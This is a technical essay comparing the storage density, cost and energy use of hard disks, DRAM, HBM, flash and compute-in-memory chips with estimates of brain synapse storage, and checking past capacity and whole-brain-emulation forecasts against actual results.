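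Seagate demonstrated a HAMR disk with 1.6 gigabits per square millimetre in 2012 but did not sell such drives in large numbers until 2024. One reason for the delay was the difficulty of making a durable heater. A bit is only tens of nanometres wide, but a lens cannot focus a laser beam to a spot much smaller than half its wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres. The head so needs a tiny metal antenna to concentrate the light. Early antennas were mostly gold, and the heat deformed them long before the end of a drive's expected life of several years.

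The platters were difficult too. The iron and platinum atoms form the right crystal structure only at high temperatures, which also tend to make the grains grow and merge. The lubricant on the platter has to survive repeated heating. A drive with ten platters also needs twenty heads, each with its own laser.

Manufacturers also had easier ways to increase drive capacity. Filling the case with helium, which drags on the platters less than air does, let them use thinner platters and fit more of them. Shingled recording raises density by overlapping neighbouring tracks like roof tiles, but changing one track means rewriting those that overlap it. These methods kept capacity growing while HAMR was late, and reduced the pressure to sell it before it was reliable.

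HAMR has since spread quickly at Seagate. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* reports that by July 2026 HAMR made up 40% of the capacity Seagate shipped in its large data-centre drives, and that the company expects 70% a year later. The capacity of Seagate's best platters rose from about 3 TB in 2024 to 4.4 TB in 2026, or 21% a year.

Western Digital (WD) is about three years behind. In February 2025, it expected cloud companies to finish testing its first HAMR drives by late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Western Digital to unveil 44TB HAMR HDDs in 2026, 100TB in 2030*. 鲍's *西部数据电话会*, a Chinese report on WD's October 2026 earnings call, puts the end of testing at two of these customers in the first quarter of 2027 and volume shipments in the first half of that year.

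### Three forecasts and their results

In 2009 Mark Kryder and Chang Soo Kim estimated what disks would offer in 2020, as a standard for judging memory technologies that might replace them. They assumed growth of 40% a year and projected that a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would store about 40 TB and cost about $40. In 2020 such a drive stored about 2 TB, so the projected capacity was 20 times too high.

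The 40 TB forecast was also higher than its own growth rate justified. A 2.5-inch platter held about 0.3 TB in 2009. Eleven years of 40% growth would have brought that to 12 TB, or 24 TB for a two-platter drive. Reaching 40 TB required about 46% a year, unless Kryder and Kim started from a denser disk than those on sale. Actual growth was about 12% a year. By 2014 the forecast had clearly failed, because platters had reached only 0.6 TB and meeting the target would have taken growth of about 80% a year.

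The Advanced Storage Technology Consortium, a group of disk makers and their suppliers, published a more cautious roadmap in about 2014. The consortium expected HAMR drives around 2017, and later disks that combined HAMR with patterned platters, on which each bit has its own island of magnetic material. No manufacturer sells patterned platters. The consortium forecast a density of 10 terabits per square inch, or 15.5 gigabits per square millimetre, in 2025, enough for drives of about 100 TB. This required growth of about 25% a year from the 2014 density. The best disks of 2025 had 3.3 gigabits per square millimetre, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 4.7.

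Capacity fell short by less than density did. The largest drive of 2025 held 36 TB, about a third of the expected 100 TB. Manufacturers partly made up for the lower density by fitting ten platters, whereas six would have been enough for 100 TB at the roadmap's density.

A much longer projection, made in 2015 only to give a plausible number for fiction, put the first petabyte platter in about 2070. It was based on the 0.6 TB platters of 2014 and growth of 15% a year, which gives an exact result of 2067. Platters had grown at that rate over the previous five years, but growth then slowed. By 2026 a 2.5-inch platter should have held 3.2 TB, but such platters still hold about 1 TB. Manufacturers have largely stopped developing that size, so a fairer comparison is with a hypothetical 2.5-inch platter that uses the recording technology of Seagate's newest large platters. It would hold about 2 TB,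 and the projected figure is still 1.6 times higher. At 8.5% a year, the average for disks from 2012 to 2025, the petabyte platter would arrive just after 2100.

A 2.5-inch platter that holds a petabyte will probably never arrive. Each bit would have about half a square nanometre, the area of about seven atoms. The smallest stable grain of iron and platinum covers about 9 square nanometres, so even with one grain per bit, the platter could hold only about 50 TB, which growth of 15% a year would reach in about 2045. A reply to the projection raised the more practical question of whether spinning platters would survive competition from flash.

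| Forecast | Assumed growth per year | Predicted | Actual | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryder and Kim, 2009 | 40% | 40 TB in a two-platter 2.5-inch drive, 2020 | about 2 TB | 20 |
| Industry consortium, about 2014 | about 25% | 15.5 gigabits per mm², 2025 | 3.3 gigabits per mm² | 4.7 |
| Platter projection, 2015 | 15% | 3.2 TB per 2.5-inch platter, 2026 | about 1 TB, or 2 TB with the best recording technology | 3.2, or 1.6 |

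All three were too optimistic. Kryder and Kim's error is the most useful warning, because they knew the technology well and were forecasting only 11 years ahead. They assumed that growth would continue at a rate that had depended on a change of recording method in 2005, but the next change came about a decade too late to sustain it.

### The largest drives and the makers' roadmaps

The largest hard disk shipping in late 2026 is Seagate's 44 TB drive. It has ten platters of just over 4 TB each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*. Seagate says it is shipping the drive in volume to two large cloud companies. Western Digital's largest is a 40 TB drive with shingled tracks and no laser. Customers were already testing it when the company presented its roadmap in February (Western Digital, 2026).

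Seagate's next drives will hold more than 50 TB, with more than 5 TB per platter. It plans to send them to customers for testing in late 2027 and start shipping them in 2028. Cloud companies usually test a new drive for six to twelve months, so Tom's Hardware expects large volumes only in 2029. 鲍 (2026), in *希捷电话会*, a report on Seagate's October earnings call, adds that the move from 4 to 5 TB per platter is going better than the company expected and that 6 TB should follow fairly quickly. Seagate also intends to stay at ten platters, so drive capacity can grow only as fast as areal density. Channel Post MEA's *Seagate Delivers High Capacitay Hard Drives with Next-Generation Mozaic 4+* gives a long-term goal of 10 TB per platter, or 100 TB per drive, but no date.

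Tom's Hardware's *Western Digital unveils massive 40TB HDD with energy-assisted recording tech* (2026) reports that WD plans a 100 TB HAMR drive by 2029. A year earlier, the company had planned to reach 80 to 100 TB by 2030. In October 2026, WD said that customers would begin testing its second generation of HAMR drives in the second half of 2027. Those drives would hold 55 TB on eleven 5 TB platters and probably ship in 2028, so capacity would have to nearly double in about a year to meet the 2029 target.

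Toshiba's schedule is slower. Shilov (2026) reports in *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom* that the company's 30 TB class is still on the way and that 65 and 100 TB drives are due in 2030 and beyond.

WD's plan to go from 40 TB in 2026 to 100 TB in 2029 would take growth of 36% a year, almost the rate that Kryder and Kim assumed. Seagate's plan for 2028 requires only about 7% a year from its present 44 TB. Seagate's date is much more believable, and WD's 100 TB drive will more likely appear in the 2030s.

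### When a disk drive will match the brain

A standard 3.5-inch drive measures about 147 by 102 by 26 millimetres, or 390,000 cubic millimetres. It would have to hold 49 to 73 TB to match the synaptic figure. Seagate's 44 TB drive, which stores about 0.9 billion bits per cubic millimetre, falls just below that range. KIOXIA's densest solid-state drive stores 27 times as much in the same volume.

At 3.3 gigabits per square millimetre and a thickness of 10 nanometres, the magnetic film itself holds about 330 trillion bits per cubic millimetre, more than a hundred times the density of KIOXIA's newest flash array. But a drive with ten platters has only twenty films, with a combined thickness of 0.2 micrometres in a case 26 millimetres high. Manufacturers cannot stack the films as they stack flash layers, because a head has to fly within a few nanometres of each one. Even the platters, if they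 are half a millimetre thick, fill only about 9% of the case. The motor, the arms, the electronics and the space the moving parts need take up the rest.

The crossing date depends on how fast the capacity of the whole drive grows. The largest 3.5-inch drive held 10 TB in 2015 and 44 TB in 2026, a rise of 14% a year. Over that period, the number of platters rose from seven to ten, and the capacity of each platter grew about threefold. The extra platters contributed roughly 3 percentage points a year, and Seagate does not plan to add any more. The capacity of its drives will probably grow more slowly than 14% a year unless HAMR raises areal density faster than older methods did. The table therefore also gives dates for growth of 8.5% a year, the long-run rate for areal density alone.

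| Target | Capacity needed | On the makers' roadmaps | At 8.5% a year | At 14% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic figure, lower end | 49 TB | 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Synaptic figure, upper end | 73 TB | 2029 (WD) | 2033 | 2030 |
| Upper synaptic figure | 585 TB | no plan | about 2058 | about 2046 |

The lower end is nearly certain, because it takes only 11% more capacity and two manufacturers have suitable drives in development. A one-year delay in customer testing would move it to 2029. For the upper end, 2033 is a safer estimate than WD's 2029, given how earlier roadmaps turned out.

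To match the behavioural figure of 1,000 bits per cubic millimetre, a 3.5-inch drive needs to hold only 49 megabytes, a capacity such drives passed in the late 1980s. They may never match the upper synaptic figure, which requires 585 TB. With ten platters, a drive of that capacity would need about half the density of a disk that stored each bit in a single grain of the smallest stable size, but today's disks need several grains per bit to limit noise.

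## Working memory: density when the data must be read quickly

A flash drive holds more data than a brain-sized piece of cortex, but it delivers it through a narrow connection. A synapse takes part in a computation every time a pulse reaches it. One could therefore object to all the flash crossing dates on the grounds that the brain should be compared with working memory, which a processor can read as fast as it computes, rather than with archived bits. Packaged working memory passed the synaptic figure around 2019, about ten years after packaged flash, and is still below the upper synaptic figure.

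### The energy cost of distance

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, bases the objection on energy. Sending a bit along a wire requires charging the wire, and longer wires need more charge. Cannell estimates that moving a bit across a chip takes about 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per millimetre. A computer whose memory sits a few centimetres from its processor uses this energy for every bit it fetches. In a brain, the synapse that stores a value also applies it to the incoming signal, so the value doesn't need to move.

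Suppose a computer runs a model of a brain with 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic strengths, in memory 3 centimetres from the processor. Fetching them all once costs

**10¹⁵ bits × 0.1 picojoules per millimetre × 30 millimetres = 3,000 joules**

Doing so 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Over such distances, the brain has to send only the output of each neuron, and it has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses.

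The resulting 3 picojoules per bit is consistent with real hardware. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, put the energy needed to move a bit out of a memory chip at 2 picojoules, 20 times the energy needed to move it in or out of its cell. It is less certain that the energy is strictly proportional to distance. A 10-gigabit Ethernet link over copper spans 100 metres and uses 2 to 5 watts at each end. When busy in both directions, it uses at most 0.005 picojoules per bit per millimetre, a twentieth of Cannell's estimate. However, thick cables like these could not replace the billions of short wires on a chip.

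The 300-kilowatt figure also depends on how often the computer fetches each synapse's strength and how many times it uses the value. Cannell estimates that the average synapse handles a signal only about once every two seconds, so a machine that fetched each strength only when needed would use about 1.5 kilowatts. Cannell acknowledges that a computer can also use a value several times after fetching it. If 1,000 copies of the same model shared every fetch, each copy would use 300 watts, even at 100 fetches a second.

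This is a good argument about the resources needed to run a brain-like computation, but it doesn't change how many bits fit in a cubic millimetre, and comparing capacity doesn't require equal speed. Silicon is also much faster at delivering any single bit. A computer's working memory responds within about 100 nanoseconds, while a neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second.

### Why the DRAM capacitor resists shrinking

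Computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which loses its contents without power. Each DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores electric charge. A charged capacitor represents a 1 and an empty one a 0. Because the charge leaks away, the chip has to read and rewrite every cell, as often as every 32 milliseconds.

Patel and colleagues describe present-day capacitors as about 1,000 nanometres tall and tens of nanometres wide, with a charge of about 40,000 electrons. To read a cell, the transistor connects its capacitor to the bitline, a wire that serves a whole column of cells. The charge spreads over both. Woo, Elsasser and Song (2025), in *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands*, give the resulting change in the bitline's voltage as

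**ΔV = (V_cell − V_bitline) / (1 + C_bitline / C_cell)**

where *C* is capacitance, the charge stored per volt. Patel and colleagues put it at 6 to 7 femtofarads for the cell and more than 30 for the bitline. If the two start 0.55 volts apart, the bitline moves by only about 0.1 volts. An amplifier at the end of the bitline has to detect this change, and slight manufacturing differences can shift its reading by a few tens of millivolts. With half the capacitance, the signal would drop to about 54 millivolts, dangerously close to that error.

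A flash cell largely avoids this problem because its trapped charge only controls a current that comes from elsewhere. A DRAM cell's charge has to supply the signal itself, so manufacturers must keep the capacitance roughly constant as they make the cell narrower.

Capacitance depends on surface area, which for a tall cylinder is proportional to diameter times height. To keep the same capacitance, a capacitor half as wide must be twice as tall, which quadruples its ratio of height to width. The capacitors that Patel and colleagues describe are approaching 100 times as tall as they are wide. The Burj Khalifa, the world's tallest building, is about six times as tall as it is wide, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

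### Slow growth and the plans to stack cells

Manufacturers label recent DRAM generations 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for a 1z chip from SK hynix. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) gives 0.341 for 1a and 0.447 for 1b, and estimates 0.59 for 1c. Density therefore doubled over three generations. If each took about two years, it grew 12% a year, less than half the rate of flash.

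The 1b value is well established. Choe (2025), in *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, measured chips from all three large manufacturers and found values of 0.431 to 0.447. The growth rate is less certain because the series mixes manufacturers and types of DRAM. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that density had only doubled in the previous decade, or grown 7% a year, whereas at its fastest it had doubled every 18 months.

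The next step is a smaller cell layout. Present cells nominally cover 6*F*², where *F* is the width of the finest line on the chip. A grid of crossing wires could in theory fit a cell into 4*F*², but manufacturers have to stand the transistor upright underneath the capacitor to achieve this. Each cell would then take up a third less area, so up to 50% more cells would fit in the same space.

Samsung presented a 16-gigabit chip with upright transistors in 2026. Ahmad and colleagues report that most of the circuits that drive and sense its cells are now under the array, which cuts their share of the area from 17.0% to 2.7%. Combined with the smaller cell, this could raise density by a factor of at most about 1.8, equivalent to five years' growth at 12% a year. Samsung gave no density for the chip, and the chip's transistors leak more charge than conventional ones. Ahmad and colleagues still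 expect such memory to arrive late in this decade.

A more ambitious design, 3D DRAM, lays the capacitors on their sides and stacks them in layers. Choe measured the area of a 1b cell at 0.00123 square micrometres, or about 35 by 35 nanometres. A capacitor 1,000 nanometres long and 35 wide covers nearly 30 times that area when laid flat, so a chip would need about 30 layers just to match the present density.

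Beyond that point, DRAM would benefit from stacking more than flash does. If only the capacitor's height is counted, a 1b DRAM array stores about 800 billion bits per cubic millimetre, around a third as much as KIOXIA's newest flash array. But the DRAM array is a single layer about 1 micrometre tall in a die at least 37 micrometres thick, so nearly all of the die's height stores nothing. TechInsights' *Memory Technology Roadmaps* (2026) lists 3D DRAM among several designs that manufacturers are developing now that 6F² cells are nearing their limit.

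SRAM (static random-access memory), the fast memory on the processor chip, has almost stopped getting denser. An SRAM cell holds its bit in a loop of transistors, usually six, and takes up far more area than a cell that uses a capacitor. Ahmad and colleagues report that between the N5 and N2 generations of processor chips, ordinary logic circuits shrank 40% in area, while a fast six-transistor SRAM cell shrank only 2%. Such cells store about 0.04 gigabits per square millimetre. On a die ground down to 50 micrometres, that is about 0.8 billion bits per cubic millimetre, just below the synaptic figure. This estimate excludes the supporting circuits.

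### The density of a memory stack

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the densest working memory in wide use. It is a stack of DRAM dies on a base die that controls them, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. Manufacturers mount the stack right beside the processor, which keeps the connections between the two short enough to fit thousands of them.

SK hynix has shown a stack of 16 dies that holds 48 gigabytes (GB), or 384 gigabits, and belongs to HBM4, the generation introduced in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix shows 16-Hi HBM4 memory for AI accelerators* gives its footprint as about 10.5 by 12.0 millimetres. Sources disagree about the height. Zuhair, in *JEDEC Relaxes HBM4 Memory Thickness on Request of Major Manufacturers*, reports a limit of 775 micrometres, set by the industry's standards body, while Tom's Hardware gives up to 950 for 16 dies. At the lower height, the density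 is

**384 billion bits / (10.5 × 12.0 × 0.775 mm³) ≈ 3.9 billion bits per cubic millimetre**

and at the greater height it is 3.2 billion. Financial News' *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,' while SK builds ultra-high stacks* (2026) reported in August that customers were still testing the 16-die version, while a 12-die version was in mass production. A 12-die stack of 36 GB stores about 3 billion bits per cubic millimetre. HBM4 therefore holds two to four times the synaptic figure, but no more than a third of the upper one. KIOXIA's flash package is at least 50 times as dense.

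Much of the loss comes from the vertical wires. SemiAnalysis found that an older HBM die from SK hynix stored 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, just over half as much as an ordinary DRAM die of the same generation. Each die in the new stack holds 24 gigabits on a footprint of 126 square millimetres, or 0.19 gigabits per square millimetre, less than half the density of an ordinary 1b die.

HBM passed the synaptic figure around 2019, if earlier stacks had today's footprint and were 720 micrometres tall. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list maximum capacities of 8 GB per stack in 2016 and 24 GB in 2019. At the assumed size, those stacks stored up to 0.7 and 2.1 billion bits per cubic millimetre. If they were smaller, the crossing date would be closer to 2016.

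The best bare DRAM dies reached the synaptic figure earlier, probably between 2011 and 2013. An 8-gigabit die from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT, comparable to chips of about 2014, stores 0.101 gigabits per square millimetre. At a thickness of 50 micrometres, half to three-quarters of that density would match the synaptic figure, and DRAM density was still doubling every 1.5 to 3 years at the time. Choe reports HBM dies as thin as 37 micrometres. An ordinary 1b die ground that thin would hold 12 billion bits per cubic millimetre, equal to the upper synaptic figure.

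HBM would need 146 GB in a stack of the present size to reach that figure. A roadmap from KAIST, a Korean university, forecasts 80 GB per stack in 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM development roadmap revealed*. Wccftech gives 96 to 120 GB for the next generation, due in 2032. If this growth from 48 GB in 2026 continues, the crossing would come between about 2033 and 2036, or later if stacks become taller.

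*Samsung reveals next-gen memory with stacked HBM and 400-layer NAND* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a more ambitious Samsung concept called zHBM, which stacks memory on top of the processor and would have more than ten times the memory density of the 2029 generation. If density here means bits per volume, zHBM would hold about 66 billion bits per cubic millimetre. Even a solid block of the newest DRAM dies, each ground to 20 micrometres, would hold only about 30 billion, so Samsung may be measuring something else, such as capacity per unit of processor area.

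### Adding the processor and its cooling

HBM is useful only next to a processor, and a brain's volume includes whatever does the computing, so a fair comparison counts the processor's volume too. TweakTown's *Future of next-gen HBM* gives KAIST's figures for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 AI processor. The processor and 288 to 384 GB of HBM4 share a silicon base of 46.2 by 48.5 millimetres. If the assembly is 1 millimetre high, it stores 1.0 to 1.4 billion bits per cubic millimetre, which is close to the synaptic figure.

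However, Rubin draws 2,200 watts in a space of about 2 cubic centimetres, so it needs a circuit board to supply the current and a liquid-cooled plate to remove the heat. If these bring the module to 100 by 100 by 30 millimetres, it stores only 8 to 10 million bits per cubic millimetre, 100 to 200 times less than the synaptic figure. The module's size is a guess, but halving or doubling it would still leave the density well below the synaptic figure.

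| Level | Bits per cubic millimetre, 2026 | Synaptic figure | Upper synaptic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM die, 37 micrometres thick | 12 to 16 billion | 2011 to 2013 | about 2023 |
| HBM stack | 3 to 4 billion | about 2019 | 2033 to 2036 |
| Processor and HBM | 1.0 to 1.4 billion | about 2026 | not yet |
| SRAM die, 50 micrometres thick | about 0.8 billion | not yet | not yet |
| Processor and HBM with board and cooling | about 10 million | not yet | not yet |

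### Reading the whole store once

Woo and colleagues use a measure called fill frequency, which is bandwidth divided by capacity, or the number of times a second a device can read everything it holds. A 48 GB HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 GB a second has a fill frequency of 34. Cannell estimates that the average synapse handles a signal 0.5 times a second.

The table applies this to a store of 100 terabytes, within the earlier estimate of 45 to 120 terabytes for a whole brain. The capacity, speed and power of each device are Ma and Patterson's rough values. All the devices read at full speed in parallel, and the energy is their total power multiplied by the time. High-bandwidth flash is a proposed product that would stack flash dies in the same way as HBM. DDR5 modules are ordinary server memory.

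| Store of 100 terabytes | Number of devices | Time to read everything | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash cards, 4 TB each | 24 | 17 minutes | 1.2 million joules |
| High-bandwidth flash, 512 GB each | 195 | 0.3 seconds | up to 4,900 joules |
| DDR5 modules, 64 GB each | 1,560 | 1.3 seconds | 24,000 joules |
| HBM4 stacks, 48 GB each | 2,080 | 0.03 seconds | 2,400 joules |
| Brain, one pulse per synapse | – | 2 seconds | 40 joules |
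| Brain, 145 pulses per synapse | – | 5 minutes | 5,800 joules |

The two rows for the brain assign its entire 20 watts to reading. With one pulse per synapse, the brain uses one-sixtieth as much energy as HBM, but one pulse is not enough to determine a synapse's strength. With the 145 pulses calculated earlier, the brain uses more energy than HBM and takes about 10,000 times as long.

A brain doesn't need to read out its synapses like this, because it uses only the combined effect of many of them. So Cannell's argument holds for computing with stored values but not for retrieving them. The brain also still uses energy to move data, even though it stores values in the synapses. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the cortex's grey matter uses about 3 watts, including 1.67 watts for communication and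 only 0.05 watts for computation.

The flash cards are slow mainly because of their connection. High-bandwidth flash would give similar cells a far wider connection. If its stacks are the size of HBM4 stacks, they will store about 42 billion bits per cubic millimetre, well above the upper synaptic figure, and read every bit three times a second. That would answer the objection for reading.

Nobody has yet shown that flash can do this. Son, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* that 16 dies of existing fast flash deliver only 87 to 262 GB a second, far below the target of 1,600. They simulated computers that use such stacks to run large language models, the systems behind chatbots. With stacks based on today's flash, reading was so slow that up to 95% of the capacity went unused.

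Writing is a bigger obstacle because flash cells wear out. Even durable ones that store a single bit are reliable for only about 100,000 rewrites, and three years of use required far more than that in most of the scenarios Son and colleagues simulated. Ma and Patterson would therefore keep only rarely changed data in this kind of flash and leave the rest in DRAM. Synapses, by contrast, have to store new memories in the same place where they use old ones.

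### Memory that computes in place

The most direct answer to Cannell is to build memory that does the computing itself, for example by putting small processors on the DRAM die. Patel and colleagues estimate that an HBM die's connections can carry only about a sixteenth of the data rate its cells could supply, so processors on the die could receive data much faster. But they take up space, and Ma and Patterson list lower memory density among the drawbacks.

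Another way is to let the memory cells do the arithmetic. In a crossbar, horizontal and vertical wires form a grid with a memristor at every crossing, a device whose electrical conductance can be set and then stays as it is. To multiply a list of inputs by the stored values, the chip applies each input as a voltage on one horizontal wire. The current through each memristor is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up on the vertical wires:

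**I_j = Σ_i G_ij × V_i**

Here *V* is an input voltage, *G* a stored conductance and *I* an output current. The grid performs all its multiplications in one step, without moving the stored values. A synapse does much the same when it scales an incoming signal before the neuron adds up its inputs.

IBM's research chip HERMES works this way, with memory devices that change conductance when heat switches their material between a crystalline and a disordered state. Each of its 64 cores holds a grid of 256 by 256 values, so the chip holds 4.2 million in total. Katti and colleagues give its area as 144 square millimetres. If IBM ground the chip down to a thickness of 50 micrometres, it would hold about 0.6 million values per cubic millimetre. A cubic millimetre of cortex has half a billion synapses, over 800 times as many.

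An older IBM chip, TrueNorth, comes closer to the cortex's density. It stores its values in SRAM next to the computing circuits and fits 256 million synapses on 430 square millimetres. At the same thickness, that is about 12 million per cubic millimetre, a fortieth of the cortex's figure.

The memory devices themselves can be much smaller. Patel and colleagues describe a magnetic memory array that SK hynix and Kioxia demonstrated in 2022. It holds 0.49 gigabits per square millimetre, which is denser than a 1b DRAM chip, but it only stores data. In chips that compute, the surrounding circuits, including those that convert between digital numbers and analogue voltages, take up most of the area.

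HERMES already matches the brain in energy per use of a stored value. In its low-precision mode, it performs up to 63.1 trillion operations a second on 6.49 watts. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, each use of a stored value takes about 0.2 picojoules. A brain that runs on 20 watts and uses each of its 200 trillion synapses once every two seconds also spends about 0.2 picojoules per use. But HERMES reaches this efficiency by using each of its 4.2 million values about 7.5 million times a second, while the brain has nearly 50 million times as many values and uses each one rarely.

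## The 2008 brain emulation roadmap and a 2013 chip forecast, checked against results

A computer that runs a model of a brain must store the brain's wiring and the momentary state of every part, as well as its memories. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated how much data this involves and when a million dollars would buy enough memory to hold it. For a network of spiking neurons, which signal with discrete pulses, they predicted 2019. Flash drives reached the necessary price almost exactly on time, and hard disks about ten years early. Working memory, whose price trend the forecast used, was still roughly forty times too expensive.

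### From biological detail to dollars

Whole brain emulation is a proposed computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. Nobody knows how detailed it would need to be, so Sandberg and Bostrom described 11 levels of detail, from large functional modules down to the quantum states of molecules. Experts invited to a 2007 workshop in Oxford generally agreed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Level 4 is the network of spiking neurons. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into compartments and tracks their voltages, currents and ions. Level 6 adds metabolites, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry, and level 7 adds proteins and gene activity.

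For each level, they multiplied three numbers:

**storage = number of parts × values per part × bytes per value**

A spiking network model of the brain has about 10¹⁵ connections. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes for each, four to identify what it connects and four for its state, for a total of 8,000 terabytes (TB). For an electrophysiological model, they counted 10¹⁵ compartments with ten one-byte values each, or 10,000 TB. They called these counts debatable, but a tenfold error moves a forecast date by only about five years.

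| Level | What the model stores | Terabytes | Affordable at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections, 8 bytes each | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 bytes each | 10,000 | 2019 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 bytes each | 1 million | 2029 |
| 7. Proteins | 10¹⁶ compartments, 1,000 bytes each | 10 million | 2034 |

The years come from a curve that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to historical prices. The amount of RAM (working memory, now nearly always DRAM) that a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every 4.8 years. The amount of hard disk storage a dollar could buy had grown tenfold every 3.5 years since 1980. The table uses the slower RAM trend. A budget of a billion dollars makes each date 14.4 years earlier, or three tenfold steps.

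These price forecasts do not account for the space the memory takes up. The largest 2.5-inch flash drive of 2018 held 30.72 TB, so 8,000 TB would have filled about 27 litres, roughly 20 times the volume of a brain.

### The 2019 dates and actual prices

To meet the 2019 dates, memory had to cost $125 per terabyte for the spiking network and $100 for electrophysiology. DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a price list from an American technical college, covers 2007 to 2022. The table's early 2026 prices for RAM come from a personal blog, Battle Penguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?*, and those for a 2 TB flash drive and a 24 TB hard disk come from Tom's Hardware (2026).

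| Date | RAM, $ per TB | Flash drives, $ per TB | Hard disks, $ per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 20,000 | – | 200 |
| November 2008 | 26,000 | – | 120 |
| November 2013 | 10,000 | 730 | 50 |
| May 2019 | 5,300 | 150 | 37.50 |
| September 2022 | 3,150 | 100 | 19 |
| Early 2026 | 11,560–14,840 | about 145 | about 25 |

In May 2019, RAM for the spiking network cost about $42 million and RAM for electrophysiology $53 million. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated in 2007 dollars, and $1 million in 2007 was worth about $1.2 million in 2019. After that adjustment, RAM was still 34 to 43 times too expensive.

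Flash for the spiking network cost $1.2 million that month, exactly the adjusted budget. Prices were falling fast. Slashdot's *512GB SSDs' Price-Per-GB Estimated To Fall Below $0.1* (2019) quotes a TrendForce forecast that PC makers might pay less than $100 per terabyte by the end of the year. DigiPen lists $110 in January 2020, so flash for electrophysiology also became affordable within months of the forecast date.

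Hard disks had fallen to the price needed for the spiking network by November 2008, the year the roadmap came out. That made it affordable to store the data, but not necessarily to run the model.

The RAM forecast started from the right price, $20,000 per terabyte in 2008. A tenfold fall every 4.8 years would have brought that to about $100 in 2019. But RAM cost $5,000 per terabyte in September 2012 and $5,300 in May 2019, so the price had no lasting fall for nearly seven years.

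The fitted trend also described past prices fairly well. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* reports that prices fell tenfold every 5.1 years between 1957 and 2018. But from 2010 onwards they fell only 15% a year, or tenfold in 14 years, and a second dataset gives 18.5 years for a tenfold fall. At the 14-year rate, RAM for the spiking network would become affordable in about 2042 instead of 2019.

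The disk trend was even further off. A tenfold fall every 3.5 years from April 2008 would have brought a terabyte of disk down to 14 cents by May 2019, but it cost about 280 times as much. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* dates the flattening of the price trend to about 2011. Disks still met the roadmap's price because they were already within a factor of two of it in 2008.

By early 2026, a memory shortage had raised the price of RAM for the spiking network to between $92 million and $119 million. TechSpot (2026) reported in August that memory was back at 2007 prices. Flash for the same model cost about $1.2 million and disks $200,000. Adjusted for inflation, the original $1 million was by then roughly $1.6 million, so flash remained affordable.

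The 2029 date for metabolites looks unlikely to be met, even with disk storage. It requires a price of $1 per terabyte, one twenty-fifth of the price in early 2026. If disk prices fall 13% a year, the average that Lauhoff and Shahidi found for 2012 to 2025, they will reach $1 per terabyte in about 2049. For a budget of a billion dollars, the roadmap's date for metabolites was about 2015. A million terabytes of disk storage cost $40 million that year, but the same amount of RAM cost $9 billion.

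### The same levels as densities

Dividing each level's data by the volume of a brain gives the density an electronic store would need to be no larger than the brain it describes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts that volume at roughly 1 to 1.4 litres. The table uses 1.4 litres, which gives the lowest densities. For a brain of 1.25 litres, they would be 12% higher.

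| Level | Bits per cubic millimetre | Comparison with flash in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 46 billion | a 2 TB memory card is twice as dense, the densest drive half as dense |
| Electrophysiology | 57 billion | a 2 TB memory card is 1.7 times as dense |
| Metabolites | 5.7 trillion | 2.2 to 2.6 times the density of the bare cell array |
| Proteins | 57 trillion | 22 to 26 times the density of the bare cell array |

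Flash has therefore reached the first two levels in packages and memory cards, but not in drives. The 1 TB microSD cards that went on sale in 2019 stored about 48 billion bits per cubic millimetre, which is dense enough for the spiking network. The price forecast happened to be for the same year. KIOXIA's densest drives take up 2.7 litres to store 8,000 TB, about twice the volume of a brain.

No flash product could store the metabolite level in the volume of a brain. It would take about 4,070 of the same drives, with a combined volume of 330 litres. Even a solid block of KIOXIA's newest cell array the size of a brain, without circuits or packaging, would hold less than half of the data. Extra layers would not help, because they do not make the array denser.

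### Why a description is larger than the memories

The spiking network needs 8,000 TB, which is 67 to 178 times the 45 to 120 TB that a whole brain's synapses might store. Part of the difference comes from the number of synapses, since Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 1,000 trillion and AI Impacts estimates 180 to 320 trillion. The rest comes from allowing 64 bits for each connection, compared with the 2 to 3 bits that the size of a spine can represent.

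Half of those 64 bits are an address that records where the connection leads. A computer file needs this record, but the brain doesn't, because an axon physically touches its target. Another estimate in the roadmap's appendix, by the neuroscientist John Fiala, uses 48 bits to identify each synapse, 36 for each of the two neurons it joins and 8 for its state, so labels take up 120 of its 128 bits.

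The finer levels add data about the brain's activity at one moment. Voltages change within milliseconds and hold no lasting memory, but a simulation needs their current values. Similarly, a file listing the position and direction of every magnetic grain on a hard disk would be far larger than the files stored on the disk.

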